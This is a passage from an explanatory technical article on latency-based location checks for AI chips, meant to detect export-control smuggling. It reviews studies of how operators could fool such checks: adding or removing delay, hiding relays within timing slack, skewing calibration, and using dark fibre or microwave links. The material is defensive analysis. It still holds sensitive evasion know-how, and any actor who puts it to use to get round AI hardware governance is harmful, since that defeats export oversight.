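| What the cheat can do | Signal speed it assumes | Median miss | Median area of overlap |
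|---|---|---|---|
| Add delay, as in Gill and colleagues | Two-thirds of light speed | 6,300 km | 4.1 million km² |
| Add delay | One-third of light speed | 3,800 km | 17.3 million km² |
| Add or remove delay | One-third of light speed | 1,100 km | 2 million km² |
| Add or remove delay, knowing its true delay to each landmark | Estimated for each landmark | 700 km | Under 1 million km² |

The first cheat did much worse here than in the 2010 study because it was attempting much longer moves, many of them between continents.

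Forgeries were also harder to detect when the cheat could remove delay. A verifier that rejected every overlap larger than 2 million square kilometres would turn away 8% of honest machines and still accept 71% of the forgeries by the third cheat in the table.

Forgeries were rarely accurate to within tens of kilometres. The third cheat landed within 100 kilometres of its target in just over 50 of its 2,550 attempts against CBG, or about 2%. The researchers' earlier report, *On the Evasion of Delay-Based IP Geolocation* (2014), includes an attempted move of 6,657 kilometres that missed its target by 38 kilometres. A typical forgery would put the machine in roughly the intended part of a continent.

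The methods of removing delay do not work against a signed reply to a fresh challenge. Abdou and colleagues recommend that the landmark store the sending time locally and put unpredictable data in each message, so that the other machine cannot answer before the message arrives. Sending messages at irregular intervals is a weaker remedy, because a cheating machine can still estimate the average interval. A location check that timed an ordinary ping and collected the chip's signature separately would again be vulnerable to these methods.

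With those precautions, an operator has only the abilities in the first two rows of the table. The second cheat works better than the first only because it uses a more realistic estimate of the speed of internet traffic, which reduced the median miss by 40%. Signatures don't prevent an operator from manipulating best-fit locations, because the operator can still delay a reply that the chip has correctly signed.

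### Whose clock, and which direction?

A chip check would have the same weakness as the first kind of ping if the verifier relied on the chip to report when it sent its message. Messages from the chip in Shanghai take 24.24 milliseconds to reach Osaka. If the chip's clock runs 20 milliseconds ahead, they appear to take 4.24 milliseconds, and the distance bound falls from 4,848 kilometres to 848. The chip then appears to be closer to Osaka than the honest chip in Tokyo, whose bound was 933 kilometres. Signing the time wouldn't help if the chip got it from a host computer or time server under the operator's control, because the chip would sign whatever false time it received.

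A landmark can avoid the problem by using only its own clock. Abdou and colleagues suggest that, instead of storing a sending time for every challenge, the landmark can put the time in the message along with a code that only the landmark can compute. It can then detect any change to the time when the reply comes back.

A landmark that times the round trip on one clock cannot measure how long each direction took. It usually halves the total, which assumes that both directions took the same time, but they often differ. In *CPV* (2015), Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot measured delays between 80 pairs of PlanetLab computers, and in 55% of the pairs the faster direction took less than three-quarters as long as the slower one. Between two computers about 950 kilometres apart, the median delay was 30 milliseconds one way and 16 the other.

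If a signal takes 16 milliseconds in one direction and 30 in the other, halving the round trip gives 23 milliseconds, which is wrong for both directions. This error would distort an estimate of position, but the distance bound of 4,600 kilometres remains valid. If the verifier knew that one direction took only 16 milliseconds, it could reduce the bound to 3,200 kilometres, but measuring that delay would require trustworthy clocks at both ends.

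The landmark's report also has to be accurate. IAPS cites work by Jiang and colleagues (2021) in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks moved the estimated location by about 700 kilometres. The threshold rule is more vulnerable to false reports, since one corrupt landmark can make a chip pass by reporting a fast reply. The chip's signature shows that it answered, but the landmark reports how long the answer took. Requiring fast replies to two independently run landmarks would help, though the verifier would have to place both close to the chip's claimed location.

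### Client Presence Verification

*CPV* is short for Client Presence Verification, a method for checking that a computer is inside a chosen area. It measures delays in a way that makes selective delay much less useful. Three servers form a triangle around the place where the computer claims to be, and the check then has three steps:

1. Each server sends the computer a signed note of the current time, and the computer forwards the note to all three servers. The servers, whose clocks agree, record how long each note took to travel from one server to another through the computer.
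2. For each pair of servers, the notes have travelled in both directions. The servers keep the smaller of the two times, which gives them three sums, and solve three simultaneous equations to estimate the computer's delay to each server.
3. The servers treat the delays as lengths and compare areas. If the computer is inside the triangle, lines from it to the corners divide the triangle into three smaller ones whose areas add up to the whole. If it is outside, the three areas add up to more.

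The servers repeat the process many times and accept the claim if the areas match closely enough in a large enough share of the rounds.

Suppose the three sums are 7, 8 and 9 milliseconds, which gives delays to the servers of 3, 4 and 5. If the computer holds back notes so that the last sum rises to 13, the calculated delays become 1, 6 and 7. The computer now looks closer to one server but further from the other two. Abdou and colleagues prove that this can never make a computer outside the triangle appear to be inside it. Every point inside the triangle has a shorter total distance to at least one pair of servers than the outside computer does, so at least one sum would have to fall, and holding back notes can only raise the sums.

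The proof applies to points on a flat surface, and internet delays fit that model only roughly. The servers therefore have to allow some error when they compare the areas, which may let some manipulation of delays go undetected. The experiments did not test how much, because the computers acting as cheats claimed false locations but did not manipulate their delays.

The tests used 34 triangles in the United States and Canada, the largest about 500,000 square kilometres, and 2,447 claims to be inside them. After 600 rounds, the method wrongly rejected 13% of the honest claims and wrongly accepted 7.3% of the false ones. When the researchers left out honest computers near the edges of the triangles, the error rates fell to 2% and 1%. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the best settings for each triangle using the same computers that produced the reported results.

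A more serious problem for chips is that the computer being checked only forwards the notes and never signs anything, so another machine inside the triangle could forward them instead. Abdou and colleagues recognise that someone could build such an intermediary, and suggest making the computer solve a puzzle that takes some effort to counter it. For an AI chip, the natural solution would be to sign each note before forwarding it. The method would then depend on the secrecy of the device key, as the simpler threshold check does.

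Its advantage over a threshold is that it can confirm that a machine is inside a particular area. A verifier that only wants to know whether a chip has left for China does not need this, and without it would not have to surround each site with three servers.

### Too slow means unproven

Under the threshold rule, a slow reply doesn't show whether a chip is nearby or far away, so correctly located chips on poor connections fail along with smuggled ones. Repeating the test helps if the cause is congestion, because the verifier can keep the fastest of many replies. Abdou and colleagues report that location services typically take 10 to 20 measurements from each landmark for this reason. Testing at different times may also help, since a line that is busy for most of the day may be clear at 4 a.m.

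Repeating the measurement does not help a data centre whose traffic always takes a long route. IAPS tried a strict version of the rule with real network delays, using the speed of light in a vacuum to calculate distances, and thought that honest chips might fail in more than half of cases. The chip in Tokyo would fail, because its average round trip to Osaka is slightly longer than the 9.1 milliseconds light in a vacuum would need to travel from Osaka to Shanghai and back. A landmark in Tokyo would solve that, but a nearby landmark is harder to provide in a country with few data centres and poor connections between them.

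How much the rule harms honest operators depends on what happens after a failed check. IAPS discusses chips that would slow down or stop working if the verifier could not confirm their location. With a strict threshold, this would penalise customers in countries with poor networks. If regulators instead ignored slow replies, a smuggler could delay every reply and blame the network, and IAPS says it would be very difficult to tell whether a poor result was deliberate. The rule works best with enough landmarks to make honest failures rare, so that inspectors have time to investigate each failure.

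## How far away can the real chip be and still answer in time?

Honest response times vary, and the threshold has to be long enough for the slowest. If honest round trips from a data centre take between 8 and 12 milliseconds, a verifier must set the threshold at 12 to accept them all. A relay in the same data centre can use the 4-millisecond difference to send the challenge to a chip 400 kilometres further away and return its answer.

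This spare time is the slack. Write *T* for the threshold, *F* for the fastest honest round trip and *v* for the speed of light in fibre. A relay at the honest site that forwards the challenge over *x* kilometres of fibre adds 2*x*/*v* to the round trip, so it passes if *F* + 2*x*/*v* is no more than *T*. The furthest it can reach is therefore

*x* = *v* × (*T* − *F*) / 2

Rajaraman and colleagues, whose 5G scheme came up earlier, call this the hideable relay distance. Each millisecond of slack adds 100 kilometres to it. They present it as an estimate, not a guarantee, because *T* and *F* come from a limited sample of replies and few relayed replies will be as fast as the fastest honest one.

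The formula also assumes that the relay has the same delays as an honest chip. In the Osaka example, the threshold was 10 milliseconds, and the network alone took 9.33 milliseconds to reach Tokyo and back. If that were the fastest honest reply, the slack would be 0.67 milliseconds and the hideable distance would be 67 kilometres. But an operator who put the relay beside the Osaka landmark would avoid the slow line to Tokyo and have the full 10 milliseconds, so the chip could be up to 1,000 kilometres from Osaka.

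The distance bound is the larger figure, and it holds wherever the relay is. The hideable distance is safe to rely on only if the operator cannot avoid the delays that slow honest replies, for example because every message must pass through a particular base station.

### Where slack comes from

Congestion creates slack because it varies over time. A fixed indirect route delays every reply from a site equally, so it creates no slack if the verifier sets a separate threshold for that site. If the verifier uses one threshold for a whole country, the threshold has to allow for the worst-connected data centre, and a smuggler can gain slack by putting a relay in the best-connected one.

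A follow-up to the 2024 location-verification paper from IAPS suggests choosing landmarks with direct connections to the chip users' internet providers, since private backbone networks can add delay. It also suggests calibrating the landmarks against one another, as in constraint-based geolocation. Each landmark would have a curve giving the greatest likely distance for every delay, with about 95% of the readings inside it.

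Such a curve gives a tighter limit than the speed of light, but it is not a physical limit. About one reading in 20 comes from a machine further away than the curve allows. A smuggler with an unusually good connection could also make the chip appear closer than it is.

The computer around the chip adds more variation. IAPS says that most AI chips cannot run the exchange themselves, so the server's main processor has to handle it and pass on the chip's signed messages. Rajaraman and colleagues list the operating system, the drivers and the network card as sources of irregular delay. The threshold also has to allow for an honest server that may be busy with a customer's work when the challenge arrives. A smuggler can keep a server idle and use the spare time to relay messages over a longer distance.

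The chip also needs time to sign. If signing always takes 20 milliseconds, that time adds equally to *T* and *F* and cancels out of the formula. If it varies from 19 to 21 milliseconds, the 2-millisecond difference can hide a 200-kilometre relay.

As with payment cards, subtracting even a constant signing time from the measured delay is unsafe if the operator can speed up the signing. Leaving 20 milliseconds of signing in the measured delay would avoid this problem but add 2,000 kilometres to the distance bound.

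The cryptographic step in the 5G design takes 10 microseconds, which is too short to matter, but that figure comes from a model of processor cycles, not from timing a chip. The figure is for AES-GCM, a fast encryption method in which the chip and the verifier share a key. A public-key signature takes more computation.

To set a threshold for an existing NVIDIA chip, a verifier would need to time many signatures on that model, both idle and under load. A variation of 0.1 milliseconds would add only 10 kilometres to how far away the real chip could be, but 10 milliseconds would add 1,000 kilometres, most of the distance from Osaka to Shanghai.

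### Slack on two kinds of 5G

Rajaraman and colleagues at Texas A&M University simulated the slack in their scheme on two kinds of 5G network. The default kind, which most public networks use, handles large amounts of data efficiently but makes devices wait before sending. The other uses settings from a low-latency service designed for tasks such as remote surgery and factory control.

For each kind, they simulated 20 versions of a cell (the area one base station covers) and checked a chip 1,000 times in each. The chip was 300 metres from the base station with a clear line of sight. They set the threshold so that only one honest reply in 1,000 would exceed it.

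| | Default 5G | Low-latency 5G |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest honest round trip | 17.11 ms | 3.11 ms |
| Median honest round trip | 40.25 ms | 3.92 ms |
| Threshold | 56.40 ms | 5.72 ms |
| Slack | 39.28 ms | 2.60 ms |
| Hideable relay distance | 3,928 km | 260 km |

With a 50-kilometre fibre relay between the chip and the base station, the verifier on the low-latency network rejected 1% of replies. It rejected 27% at 150 kilometres, 99% at 250 and all of them from 300. These results fit well with the calculated limit of 260 kilometres, beyond which even the fastest replies should arrive too late.

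On default 5G, the verifier rejected only 0.4% of replies at 1,000 kilometres, 51% at 1,500 and all of them from 2,000. A relay of 1,000 kilometres would therefore have passed almost every check, but one of 3,928 kilometres, the distance the formula gives, would have failed. The formula's result depends on the 2 fastest replies out of 20,000. If the calculation ignores the fastest 1% of replies, the slack falls to 29.15 milliseconds, which corresponds to 2,915 kilometres. That is still further than the test results allow, because a relay's delay doesn't always add directly to the round trip.

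### How a transmission slot absorbs a relay's delay

A 5G base station divides time into short slots and reserves most of them for its own transmissions, so a phone or chip on the network can transmit only at certain times. In the simulated default network, devices could send only during a pair of slots every 10 milliseconds. Before sending its reply, the chip also had to use these slots to request permission to send, then wait for the base station to grant it.

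Suppose the chip's message is ready 6 milliseconds before the next slot. A relay of 500 kilometres delays the message by 5 milliseconds, but it still leaves in that slot, so the landmark measures the same delay as it would without the relay. If the message had been ready only 2 milliseconds before the slot, the same relay would have made it miss the slot and wait for the next one, 10 milliseconds later.

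The relay therefore slows some replies a great deal and others not at all. The verifier accepts most of the slowed replies too, because its threshold of 56.40 milliseconds already allows for long waits. In the simulation, relays of up to 750 kilometres added less than 1 millisecond to the median round trip, although the fibre delay was as much as 7.5 milliseconds. Past a certain length, waiting can make the added delay longer than the fibre delay. At 2,000 kilometres, the median rose by 21.7 milliseconds, while the fibre delay was 20.

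On the low-latency network, devices could send every 1.25 milliseconds, so there was much less waiting time to mask a relay's delay. The median there therefore rose as the relay got longer.

The length of a slot largely determines how long a relay the network can hide. Rajaraman and colleagues varied it while using otherwise similar settings:

| Slot length | Threshold | Hideable relay distance |
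|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 21.10 ms | 973 km |
| 0.5 ms | 10.83 ms | 499 km |
| 0.25 ms | 5.72 ms | 260 km |
| 0.125 ms | 3.79 ms | 165 km |

The shortest slots required a higher radio frequency with less range, so the team moved the chip to 100 metres from the base station for that test.

Putting the verifier's server further away had almost no effect on slack. An extra 1,000 kilometres of fibre between the server and the 5G network raised the threshold from 5.72 to 15.95 milliseconds, but it slowed every reply by nearly the same amount, so the slack rose only from 2.60 to 2.62 milliseconds. Increasing the number of routers on that route from three to ten raised the slack to 2.67 milliseconds. The verifier can allow for these delays because a relayed message still has to travel the same route from the base station to the server.

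A real cell could be faster or slower than the simulated one. The simulator lacked a low-latency feature that lets devices send without first requesting permission. In a trace of 20 checks, requesting and receiving permission took 2.27 milliseconds of the 3.65-millisecond median round trip, so adding the feature should make replies faster. But the simulated base station aimed its signal perfectly and served only one chip, while hundreds or thousands would share a cell under the proposal. If queues added 2 milliseconds to the slowest honest replies, the distance an attacker could hide would grow from 260 to 460 kilometres.

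Data centres would also need low-latency 5G, which is mostly limited to private industrial sites and a few trials by phone companies. The scheme would give each approved site its own cell, run by a licensed company independent of the chip's owner. Chips already in use lack the built-in radio, so they could not adopt the scheme through a software update.

### Timing a chip over the power line

Two members of the 5G team previously worked on PowerCATS, a scheme that sends the challenge and reply over electrical power lines. Precise timing is difficult over power lines because they are noisy and their electrical properties change as equipment switches on and off. The published model of PowerCATS leaves out queues and assumes a constant error rate.

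Rajaraman and colleagues compared the schemes by asking how far the verifier could be from an honest chip and still detect an attacker 3,000 kilometres away. They assumed the attacker had an ideal connection at the speed of light in a vacuum, which gives a round trip of 20 milliseconds. The verifier could be up to 1,410 kilometres from the honest chip with low-latency 5G, but only 291 to 619 kilometres with PowerCATS, depending on its settings. Default 5G failed at any distance because its threshold of 56.40 milliseconds would let the attacker pass easily.

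PowerCATS does worse partly because its delay starts higher (5.3 to 7.1 milliseconds each way at zero distance) and grows faster with distance. A faster version starts at 1.6 milliseconds each way, but against an attacker 6,000 kilometres away it reaches only 690 kilometres, compared with 3,370 for the best 5G setting.

The comparison helps decide where to put a verifier's server, but it doesn't show how far away the real chip could be without PowerCATS detecting the relay. Working that out requires knowing how much honest reply times vary, and the published model gives a limit on delay but no measured distribution of reply times. The two sets of results also come from different methods, a formula for PowerCATS and simulated traffic for 5G.

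### What happens when an honest chip fails

A lower threshold leaves less slack but rejects more honest replies. At the 5G study's failure rate of one in 1,000, checking 100,000 honest chips once each would produce about 100 failures.

When a chip fails a check, PowerCATS permanently disables it by erasing a key it needs to start up. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, an honest chip has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 checks. When Rajaraman and colleagues applied the PowerCATS rule to their simulated results, it disabled 9 of 20 honest chips on default 5G and 11 of 20 on the low-latency network.

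They propose instead that the verifier send a chip a signed lease each time it passes, allowing it to compute for a limited period. A chip that fails the next check stops when its lease runs out and starts again after it next passes. An honest chip would lose a little working time, but so would a smuggled one that used a short relay and failed only occasionally.

To catch that smuggler, the verifier also flags any chip that fails at least 9 of its last 1,000 checks. An honest chip should fail about once in 1,000 checks, and if failures are independent, its chance of failing 9 or more is about one in a million.

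In the simulated low-latency network, this rule flagged 14 of 20 chips with a 50-kilometre relay and all 20 with a 100-kilometre relay. It flagged none of the honest chips, and no honest chip failed more than four times. A 50-kilometre relay is hard to detect this way because it makes a chip fail 0.95% of checks, barely above the 0.9% needed to trigger a flag. More checks would probably catch more of the remaining six.

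The results are encouraging, but the test favored the method because Rajaraman and colleagues set the thresholds using the same replies that they then tested. Twenty honest chips are also too few to confirm a false-alarm rate of one in a million. Failures on a busy network may come in clusters, and a fault that slows nine consecutive replies will cause an honest chip to be flagged. The IAPS proposal would reduce this risk by comparing measurements over hours or days and acting only on a consistent pattern.

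How quickly the rule catches a smuggler depends on how often the verifier checks. With a 100-kilometre relay, half the chips triggered a flag within 374 checks. That would take about six hours at one check a minute, but more than a year at one a day. With relays of 300 kilometres or more, where every reply failed, nine checks were enough to trigger a flag.

### Keeping the fastest of 20 replies

IAPS would instead send about 20 pings in a row and use only the fastest reply. This filters out most of the delay from congestion, but it also gives a relay about 20 chances to answer in time, so the verifier must also lower the threshold.

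In the low-latency 5G results, a single reply through a 250-kilometre relay has a 1.2% chance of beating the 5.72-millisecond threshold. If the verifier kept that threshold but accepted the fastest of 20 independent replies, the relay would pass about 21% of the time.

Suppose the verifier lowers the threshold to 3.92 milliseconds, the median honest round trip. Half of honest replies are fast enough, so the chance that an honest chip fails 20 times in a row is about one in a million. The slack falls to 0.81 milliseconds, and the real chip can be at most 81 kilometres away, down from 260.

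This calculation again holds only if the replies are independent and the relay adds its full delay to even the fastest ones. Twenty pings sent within a second may not be independent, because the same congestion could delay them all.

A verifier could use the median reply time in addition to the fastest. On the low-latency network, Rajaraman and colleagues found the median stable enough to distinguish a 50-kilometre relay from a 100-kilometre one. On default 5G, the wait for a slot hid differences of that size.

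### Slow replies during calibration

All of these tests need an accurate record of how quickly honest chips reply. Rajaraman and colleagues assume the verifier has one but acknowledge that they have not worked out how to obtain it without the chip's owner interfering. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that an adversary could also manipulate the calibration of landmarks, especially with help from an internet provider.

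An owner could raise the threshold by slowing only a few replies. If the owner delayed one reply in 500 by 5 milliseconds while the verifier was calibrating the low-latency network, the slowest one in 1,000 would take at least about 8.9 milliseconds, and the verifier would raise the threshold from 5.72 milliseconds to about 8.9. The fastest honest reply would still take 3.11 milliseconds, so the hideable distance would grow from 260 to about 580 kilometres. The owner could later move the chip and use the extra time for a relay.

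Calibrating with the verifier's own equipment would make this harder, but it would still be possible if that equipment depended on the owner's building or network. A fixed upper limit on the threshold would help more. The verifier would refuse to certify a site whose honest replies were too slow or too variable for that limit, even if the cause looked innocent.

### Gdansk and Kaliningrad

A chip in Kaliningrad whose owner says it is in Gdansk is one of the hardest cases for a delay test, because a straight fibre over the 100 kilometres between the cities adds only 1 millisecond to the round trip.

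A landmark in Gdansk would have to receive a signed reply in under 1 millisecond to exclude Kaliningrad by distance alone. The threshold would have to be even lower to exclude all Russian territory, because the border is closer to Gdansk than the city of Kaliningrad is. Light can cross a city and return in about a tenth of a millisecond, but the delays from the network equipment, the host computer and the chip would have to fit in the remaining time.

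Low-latency 5G cannot meet that limit, since its fastest simulated reply took 3.11 milliseconds. Its threshold of 5.72 milliseconds gives a distance bound of 572 kilometres, which is wide enough to include Kaliningrad. The scheme could still detect the relay, because replies would arrive about 1 millisecond later than expected. A single check would usually miss this delay, but the rule that flags nine failures in 1,000 checks caught every simulated relay of this length. This works only if the verifier has calibrated accurately and can make the operator's messages pass through the Gdansk base station.

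Default 5G would be useless here. It allowed almost every reply through relays ten times as long.

IAPS thinks a chip within several hundred kilometres of its claimed location has a good chance of answering in time when the check runs over the ordinary internet. It suggests placing many landmarks close to the sites that matter, at several points within each city. This would reduce the delay for an honest chip and allow a shorter threshold, but it would cost more and make some landmarks easier for an adversary to reach.

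Relays are easier to detect over longer distances. IAPS puts Qingdao, in China, about 600 kilometres from Seoul, so a relay between them would add at least 6 milliseconds over fibre. The simulated low-latency network rejected every reply at that distance, so it didn't need to count repeated failures. Sites as close to a restricted country as Gdansk is may need another source of location evidence, and IAPS and O'Gara and colleagues both suggest authenticated satellite signals for such places.

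## Can a relay use a faster route than the verifier assumes?

No relay between Osaka and Shanghai can beat a signal that travels straight between the cities at the top speed of its medium. It is much easier to beat the public internet, because internet traffic rarely takes a straight path. Forwarding can therefore only add delay relative to the physical minimum, but a relayed reply can still arrive early if the verifier expects it to take as long as ordinary internet traffic.

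Ordinary traffic can take much longer than the minimum possible time. IAPS reports average round trips from Seoul of 356 milliseconds to Shanghai and 349 to Bratislava. Shanghai is about 870 kilometres from Seoul and Bratislava about 8,200, so a round trip over straight fibre would take roughly 9 milliseconds to Shanghai and 82 to Bratislava. The actual traffic takes about 40 times the minimum to Shanghai and about four times the minimum to Bratislava.

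Almost any detour is quicker than a direct connection that slow. In the IAPS example, the average round trip between Osaka and Shanghai is 48.48 milliseconds, so a relay in Osaka would be faster than the direct connection from Seoul to Shanghai if the round trip between Seoul and Osaka took less than 307 milliseconds. Over a straight fibre, that round trip would take about 8 milliseconds.

Network researchers call it a triangle inequality violation when a detour takes less time than the direct route. This happens because internet providers choose routes based on commercial agreements, congestion and access to cables, so the route they choose may be much longer than the shortest path. The distances still obey the inequality, so the distance bound still holds.

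### How often a detour is quicker

In *Shortcuts through Colocation Facilities* (2017), Kotronis, Nomikos and colleagues looked for such detours across the whole internet. Colocation facilities are buildings where many companies keep servers and internet providers connect their networks. Anyone can rent a virtual machine in the largest ones, so they are natural places for a relay.

In each of 45 rounds over four weeks, the researchers chose about 82 measuring devices on consumer internet connections, each in a different country. They timed pings between pairs of these devices, then timed the two legs of routes through possible relays and added the two times. They considered only relays that could have been faster than the direct route if signals had travelled in straight lines at the speed of light in fibre. They compared about 90,000 direct routes with 29 million relayed ones.

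Sending traffic through the best relay in a colocation facility was faster than sending it directly in 76% of cases. The median improvement was more than 10 milliseconds, and in 6% of cases it was more than 100 milliseconds. Ten relays in six large facilities were enough to improve 58% of all cases. Relays in a different country from both devices helped most, probably because they forced the traffic off a roundabout route.

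These figures probably overstate what a chip smuggler would gain. Data centres usually have better connections than homes do, which leaves less room for improvement. The researchers also added up separate measurements instead of forwarding messages, so their totals leave out the relay's handling time. But the study used only public connections, and a smuggler can also rent a private one.

### Limits learned from ordinary traffic

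A verifier is at risk when it uses a rule based on past traffic to convert delay into distance. IAPS based its proposed calibration curve on the system in *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024), which was designed for blockchain networks where some participants earn rewards for being in a particular place and so have a reason to lie about their location.

Each landmark measures the round-trip time to many servers at known locations, plots their distances against their delays and joins the outermost points to form its curve.

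In one of their plots, replies that took 30 milliseconds came from servers between about 400 and 1,500 kilometres away. The landmark would therefore calculate that a machine with that reply time was at most about 1,500 kilometres away. But a signal in a straight fibre can travel 3,000 kilometres and back in 30 milliseconds, so a smuggler with a private line of that length could make a chip look half as far away as it is.

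Sheng and colleagues prove that their system calculates an upper limit on the distance between a machine's true and claimed locations. The proof requires that no honest landmark underestimate its distance to the machine. They argue that this holds because a cheat can delay a signed reply but cannot send it before the challenge arrives. This rules out early replies, but not a network line faster than any the landmark used for calibration.

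They found a milder version of the problem. When a landmark calibrated only on servers within 2,000 kilometres, the slowest took about 65 milliseconds to reply, but some servers further away replied sooner. They added those faster servers, some as far as 3,500 kilometres away, to the calibration. This accounts for unusually fast public routes, but not for a smuggler's private line, which would have no calibration server at the other end.

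The system performed well against false claims made over ordinary connections. The researchers tested false claims that 206 machines in Canada, Mexico, Cuba and Puerto Rico were in the mainland United States. The system rejected every claim when it required a machine to be within 1,000 kilometres of its claimed location. It also rejected eight machines in Europe and South America, with or without a VPN server in the United States. The VPN increased the calculated uncertainty, from a minimum of about 5,000 kilometres to more than 9,000 in the worst cases. However, each of these machines used only one VPN server, while Kotronis and colleagues picked the fastest of many relays. Neither test included a private line.

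The researchers also compared their curve with a limit based on the speed of light in fibre. With 450 landmarks, 95% of honest machines in the United States met the 1,000-kilometre requirement under the curve. Only 67% met it under the fibre-speed limit, because the distance circles were larger. About 85% met it under the straight-line calibration used in constraint-based geolocation. In this test, a verifier guarding against private fibre would have had to reject about a third of honest machines instead of a twentieth, or find better-placed landmarks.

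### Dark fibre

Telecoms companies often lay more optical fibre than they need. A customer can rent one of the unused strands, called dark fibre, and connect its own equipment at each end. The customer's messages then avoid the congestion and most of the indirect routing of the public internet.

Gondree and Peterson, who designed a delay-based check on where cloud companies store data, wrote in 2013 that they assume no private network "of significantly better quality than the Internet" links the sites involved (quoted by IAPS). They describe this assumption as necessary for delay-based location in general, and admit that companies renting dark fibre may undermine it.

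A calibrated limit depends on this assumption, but a limit based on the speed of light in fibre does not, because light travels no faster in a rented fibre than in a public cable. According to IAPS, most researchers make the same assumption without mentioning it, so nobody has calculated how much delay a private line could remove. It could remove at most the difference between the measured time and the time for a straight fibre. Between Osaka and Shanghai, that is 48.48 minus 13.6, or about 35 milliseconds.

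Suppose a verifier in Osaka knows that honest replies from Tokyo take 9.33 milliseconds and replies from Shanghai over public networks take 48.48 milliseconds. A 20-millisecond limit would allow for slower honest replies and reject the public replies from Shanghai. But it would also accept a smuggler's replies over a private fibre from Shanghai, even if the cable were 2,000 kilometres long, nearly 50% longer than the direct route. The 10-millisecond limit used earlier would reject the smuggler's replies even if the cable were perfectly straight.

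IAPS warns that dark fibre could make a chip appear closer to a landmark than it is, and suggests placing landmarks to limit this. The warning is too broad because it doesn't apply to the formula in the same paper. A private line could shrink the radius of the circle around Osaka from 4,848 kilometres to 1,365, the true distance to Shanghai, but no further.

It does apply to North Korea, which IAPS discounted in its Tokyo example because of the country's poor internet connections. A private line would remove that obstacle. Such a line is unlikely, but the verifier would be relying on the assumption that none exists.

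The usual figure for the speed of light in fibre, 200,000 kilometres a second, is slightly too low. *Disjoint in Name Only* (2026), a paper on hidden overlaps between internet routes, gives roughly 204,000 for the standard type of long-distance fibre, so a millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to about 102 kilometres. The 10-millisecond limit then allows 1,020 kilometres instead of 1,000. This doesn't change the result for Shanghai, but a verifier whose limit only just excludes a border should use the higher speed.

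### Microwave, hollow-core fibre and satellites

Some signals travel faster than light does in ordinary fibre. Microwaves travel through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum. Light in hollow-core fibre also travels at almost that speed, because it passes through a gas-filled or empty channel instead of solid glass. Laser signals between satellites travel through a vacuum, but they also have to travel up to orbit and back down.

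The table compares the shortest possible round-trip times between Osaka and Shanghai with the round-trip time over the public internet. The times leave out all equipment and signing delays. The satellite is halfway between the cities at an altitude of 550 kilometres, which is typical of internet satellites.

| Connection | One-way path | Round trip | Under 10 ms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public internet, measured average | Unknown | 48.5 ms | No |
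| Straight glass fibre | 1,365 km | 13.6 ms | No |
| One satellite | 1,800 km | 12.0 ms | No |
| Straight hollow-core fibre or microwave link | 1,365 km | 9.1 ms | Yes |

A satellite link would be faster than glass fibre on this route but still too slow to meet the limit. The satellite would have to orbit below about 280 kilometres to meet it, which is lower than most communications satellites fly. Satellites have a greater advantage over longer distances, where the journey up and down is a smaller part of the total.

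Microwave links need a clear line of sight, so long ones use chains of towers. Financial traders already pay for such links between some cities. Kotronis and colleagues cite an estimate that a broker whose trading platform is 5 milliseconds behind its competitors' could lose $4 million for each millisecond. Between Japan and Shanghai, however, the towers would have to cross several hundred kilometres of open sea. Lower radio frequencies can reach beyond the horizon, but they carry fewer bits per second, so even a short message takes longer to send.

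Cloud companies, including Microsoft, have begun to install hollow-core fibre between data centres. To meet the 10-millisecond limit, a hollow-core cable from Shanghai could be at most 1,500 kilometres long, only 10% longer than the direct route. Undersea cables seldom run that straight, and signing and network equipment add delay, which would reduce the maximum length further.

IAPS gives laser satellite links as an example of a faster route, but doubts that they would work because converting a signal from fibre to laser or radio and back takes time. That delay is a weak defence by itself, because the radio relays used against payment cards added only a few tens of microseconds and the best possible microwave link would have 0.9 milliseconds to spare. The geography between Osaka and Shanghai is a much greater obstacle.

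### The price of assuming vacuum speed

A verifier can guard against all of these links by calculating distances at the speed of light in a vacuum. Each millisecond of round-trip time then corresponds to 150 kilometres instead of 100, so the radius of every circle grows by half.

If the verifier assumes that signals travel at fibre speed, the honest chip's 9.33-millisecond reply from Tokyo puts it within 933 kilometres of Osaka. If the verifier assumes vacuum speed instead, the same reply puts the chip within about 1,400 kilometres. Shanghai is 1,365 kilometres from Osaka, so the verifier can no longer use this reply to rule it out.

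If *R* is the distance from the landmark to the restricted place, the vacuum rule accepts a chip only if its distance bound at fibre speed is less than two-thirds of *R*. For Osaka and Shanghai, that limit is 910 kilometres, and the Tokyo chip's bound exceeds it by 23 kilometres.

IAPS estimates that honest chips might fail this rule in more than half of cases, based on "a moderate amount of experimentation" with real delays. It does not list the sites it tried, and the failure rate would depend heavily on the distance from each site to its nearest landmark. But the estimate is plausible, because a third of honest machines failed at fibre speed in the test by Sheng and colleagues, even with 450 landmarks, and more would have failed with circles half as large again. That test differed in requiring machines to be near a claimed location, not merely outside a restricted country.

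IAPS would use fibre speed for now and switch to vacuum speed if faster links became a serious concern. This seems reasonable for Osaka and Shanghai, since a smuggler would need an almost straight link across the sea. It is harder to justify across a land border, where a few microwave towers might be enough to provide a faster link.

### Closer landmarks

Much of the difficulty the vacuum rule creates for honest chips comes from putting the landmark in the wrong city. If the landmark were in Tokyo, the nearest restricted territory would be the Russian coast, about 940 kilometres away, which gives a vacuum-speed threshold of 6.3 milliseconds. A round trip through a straight fibre across 30 kilometres of Tokyo takes 0.3 milliseconds, which would leave an honest chip about 6 milliseconds for network equipment and signing.

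The benefit is smaller when the border is closer. The table uses the IAPS distances for Seoul and Gdansk and assumes the landmark is in the same city as the honest chip.

| Landmark | Restricted place | Distance | Threshold at fibre speed | Threshold at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | Qingdao | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| Gdansk | Kaliningrad | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.67 ms |

A landmark in Seoul could exclude Qingdao under either rule if the chip signed quickly. It could not exclude North Korea, whose border is only about 50 kilometres away. The vacuum-speed threshold for that distance would be a third of a millisecond, about a tenth of the fastest reply in the low-latency 5G simulation. In Gdansk, moving the landmark closer does not reduce the time the chip and its host computer take to respond, which could easily exceed two-thirds of a millisecond.

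Landmarks are cheap compared with private lines. In 2024, IAPS estimated that a landmark server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. It estimated that dark fibre would rent for $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, or $7,800 to $117,000 a month for a line from Kaliningrad to Gdansk. IAPS describes both sets of figures as very rough.

### Who can afford a private line?

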